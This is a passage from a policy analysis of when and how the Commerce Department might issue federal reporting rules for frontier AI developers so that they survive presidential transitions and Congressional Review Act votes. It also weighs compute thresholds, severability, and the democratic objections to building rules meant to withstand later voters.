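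Commerce would probably miss that deadline. The ordinary steps up to publication take 220 to 250 days, so the rules would appear between July 22 and August 21 even if Commerce spent almost no time writing the proposals and had no comments to answer. Those dates would all fall inside the window on the 2016 calendar and close to its edge on the 2020 and 2024 calendars. Agencies can also be slow to settle details. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and a key definition was still unsettled four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

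Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, the strongest of the three because government evaluators would test models inside the companies and developers would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in December 2027, they would start in June 2029. They would start by the January 2029 inauguration only if the bill became law by July 20, 2027. Congress could not use the fast track to cancel duties written into the law, but officials chosen by the next president would run the testing and set the standards.

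A law that spelled out every duty would avoid this problem, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains why agency rules are still useful. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but xAI complies with a bare-bones, general description of its practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock opposes an earlier federal draft as written because it would override too many state laws, but he praises its rulemaking powers, which would have let Commerce set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents. He also warns that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws. A law passed in late 2027 would therefore work best if it set simple default duties that start at once, allowed interim final rules, and explicitly authorized Commerce to add detail later.

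### A rule begun in early 2029

If the next administration started drafting on February 1, 2029 and followed the careful schedule, it would publish the final rule on December 29, 2030. The Congress elected in November 2030 could use the fast track against the rule, but the president whose administration issued it could veto the resolution. The next window that mattered would open in the summer of 2032, about a year and a half after publication.

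This rule would be far more secure than one finished in May 2028. A typical court challenge would end around February 2032, almost 11 months before the January 2033 inauguration, so the officials who wrote the rule would also defend it. Under the 2024 proposal's reporting schedule, developers would file eight quarterly notifications before that inauguration, compared with two under the 2028 rule. The administration could start as late as July 2030 and still publish by May 31, 2032.

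Under this schedule, developers would have no federal duty to report until 2031. The schedule also works only for an administration that wants the rule from its first weeks. Biden issued his AI order in October of his third year, more than a year later in his term than the July 2030 cutoff would fall in the next president's.

### Design choices

Commerce has to make the same choices whichever schedule it follows, and each one costs something.

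| Choice | Reason | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for reports, incident notices and security | Congress needs a separate resolution for each, and losing one leaves the others in force | Three economic analyses and three sets of OIRA reviews in the same months |
| Severable parts within each rule | A court can strike down one part and keep the rest | Commerce must explain how each part works alone, and Congress can still cancel the whole rule |
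| Compliance before the transition | The government receives information, and companies have already paid to comply | Companies have less time to prepare and a better case for asking a court to pause the rule |
| Formal submission of the rule and its guidance to Congress, with proof of delivery | The review period runs out while a friendly president can still veto a resolution | Opponents get an early vote, and a late submission falls inside the window |
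| Thresholds that Commerce can update | The rule can keep up with the technology | A hostile administration can raise the threshold until it covers nobody |

Some of these choices need staff time in the same weeks. On the January 2027 schedule, splitting the rule into three would triple the paperwork when Commerce had the least time. Commerce might do better to publish two rules, one on the security of model weights, which the incoming party is least likely to oppose, and one on everything else. Making the rule severable takes less work, since staff need to write only a few extra pages of explanation, but they have to finish them before the final OIRA review.

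Early compliance also requires an agency that can handle what companies send. Bullock argues that the government can't build expertise in regulating AI in days or months. The Institute for Security and Technology has a similar worry about a proposal for mandatory testing by the federal AI testing center. Developers could release a model if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the center's staffing. If Commerce receives its first reports in October 2028 and has nobody to read them, the new leadership can easily argue that the rule achieves nothing.

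### Whether an early rule goes stale

Critics of early rulemaking may object that AI changes faster than agencies work. By 2029, a rule designed in 2026 may rely on a measure that no longer identifies dangerous models, and the features that protect the rule from repeal may also make it hard to update.

In September 2024, Commerce believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first to cross it, in February 2025. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranged from 10 to 80 across its slower and faster scenarios.

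Nobody has an exact count, because many developers don't publish enough information. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations but only two above 10^26, and it called its estimate for the second, Claude Opus 4, speculative. Epoch AI later listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. The current number is therefore probably in the tens, but it could be lower.

Covering 30 models instead of none is a minor failure in itself, since one developer may own several of them and the reports would cost little compared with the training. The models the threshold misses are a bigger problem. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used even less computing power for pretraining, the main first stage of training. OpenAI got better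 results by using more computing power in later stages. A rule that counted only pretraining would probably have missed the leading American company's main model of 2025.

Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the threshold laws the paper compares imposes a duty based on this computing. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

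Training runs of 10^26 operations will not be unusual for much longer. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a single Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. At Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, that is about 4.7 × 10^27 operations a month, enough to reach 10^26 about every 15 hours.

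Supporters of an early rule can reply that the 2024 proposal had a second trigger, for large computing clusters, which would have covered a company like OpenAI even if its newest model fell below the training threshold. The company would have had to answer questions about its "dual-use foundation models", which the proposal defined by size and dangerous abilities. But Commerce wrote in the preamble that it meant to cover only models that met its technical conditions, so a final rule would have to settle which models the questions cover. Supporters can also point out that the proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, and that the FRONTIER Act text from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) includes them in its 10^26 total.

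A rule issued late also goes out of date. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.5 between May and December 2028, and by a factor of 625 over the next four-year term. Growth may well be slower, as the small step from Grok-3 to Grok 4 suggests, but choosing the threshold seven months later would still do little to keep it current. The rule therefore needs a way to update its threshold, no matter when Commerce issues it.

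Commerce could do this in at least three ways:

- It could define the frontier by comparison with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The definition updates itself, but a developer may not know whether it is covered until a competitor releases something, and somebody has to choose the benchmarks.
- It could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch's median projection has about 11 new models that close to the frontier in 2030, against 235 above 10^26 by then. Officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.
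- It could add a test based on company revenue, as a federal draft described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* does. Small developers would escape the paperwork, but so would a small developer with a dangerous model.

Simply lowering the compute threshold would bring many more models under the rule. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

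The objection still has some force, because a rule that officials can easily update is also one they can easily empty. If Commerce can change the threshold by notice, new leaders could raise it to 10^30 and cover nobody without repealing anything. Commerce could limit this by allowing increases of no more than tenfold a year, or by tying the number to a published formula, so that any larger change would need a new rulemaking. Similarly, writing the questions that companies must answer into the regulation makes them harder to drop, but it also makes it harder to ask about a danger that nobody foresaw. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe their bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but whether adaptation strengthened or weakened the rules would depend on the officials in charge.

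### Whether officials should build a rule to withstand voters

A second objection would apply even if the rule stayed up to date. An administration that finishes a rule in May 2028 will have chosen the date, the number of rules and the compliance schedule partly to frustrate whoever wins in November. Congress created the lookback window so that a new majority could easily review recent rules, and officials who plan around the window are deliberately avoiding that review. The complaint about lame-duck rulemaking doesn't apply here, because the administration still has a full mandate in May.

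The objection is stronger for AI than for most subjects. The candidates in 2028 will probably disagree about how to regulate it, and the technology may look very different by then. If voters choose a president who promised to drop the reporting rule, they can reasonably expect that to happen. Some of the design choices also work only by making the rule harder to reverse. Splitting a rule means the Senate needs more time to overturn it, and companies that comply early stand to lose money if the rule disappears.

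None of these choices makes a rule permanent. A new administration can repeal it in as little as five to seven months if it takes comments and gives reasons that hold up in court, and it can stop enforcing the rule much sooner. Planning around the window mainly protects the rule from being canceled without a stated reason, and from a ban on reissuing it that would bind later administrations even if their voters wanted the rule back.

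The elected Congress that sits in 2027 and 2028 can also vote to disapprove a rule finished by May 31, but the president who issued it would probably veto the resolution. Supporters of the lookback window can therefore fairly argue that this review has little force.

Either party can use this timing. If the FCC adopted a federal standard in spring 2028 that overrode state AI laws, a Democratic majority in 2029 could not use the fast track to overturn it. People who object to early rules on principle would have to object to that one too.

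Removing the rule wouldn't necessarily free AI companies from federal control. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock writes that the government had to improvise, used powers that may not have been lawful, and gave Anthropic no due process. A published rule gives companies notice and a chance to object, and lets later voters see what they are being asked to keep or reject.

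Longer comment periods, specific findings, explanations of severability and prompt submission to Congress make a rule better or easier to review, and a careful agency would want them even if it expected the president's party to win the next election. Splitting one policy into many rules just to use up the Senate's time has no such justification.

Officials who accept part of the objection could add an end date. A rule that expired in 2032 unless Commerce renewed it would force a later administration to reconsider the threshold and the policy, which would also help keep the rule up to date. But opponents could then end the rule by doing nothing, and the Defense Production Act's lapse in 2025 shows that useful powers can expire even when Congress means to renew them.
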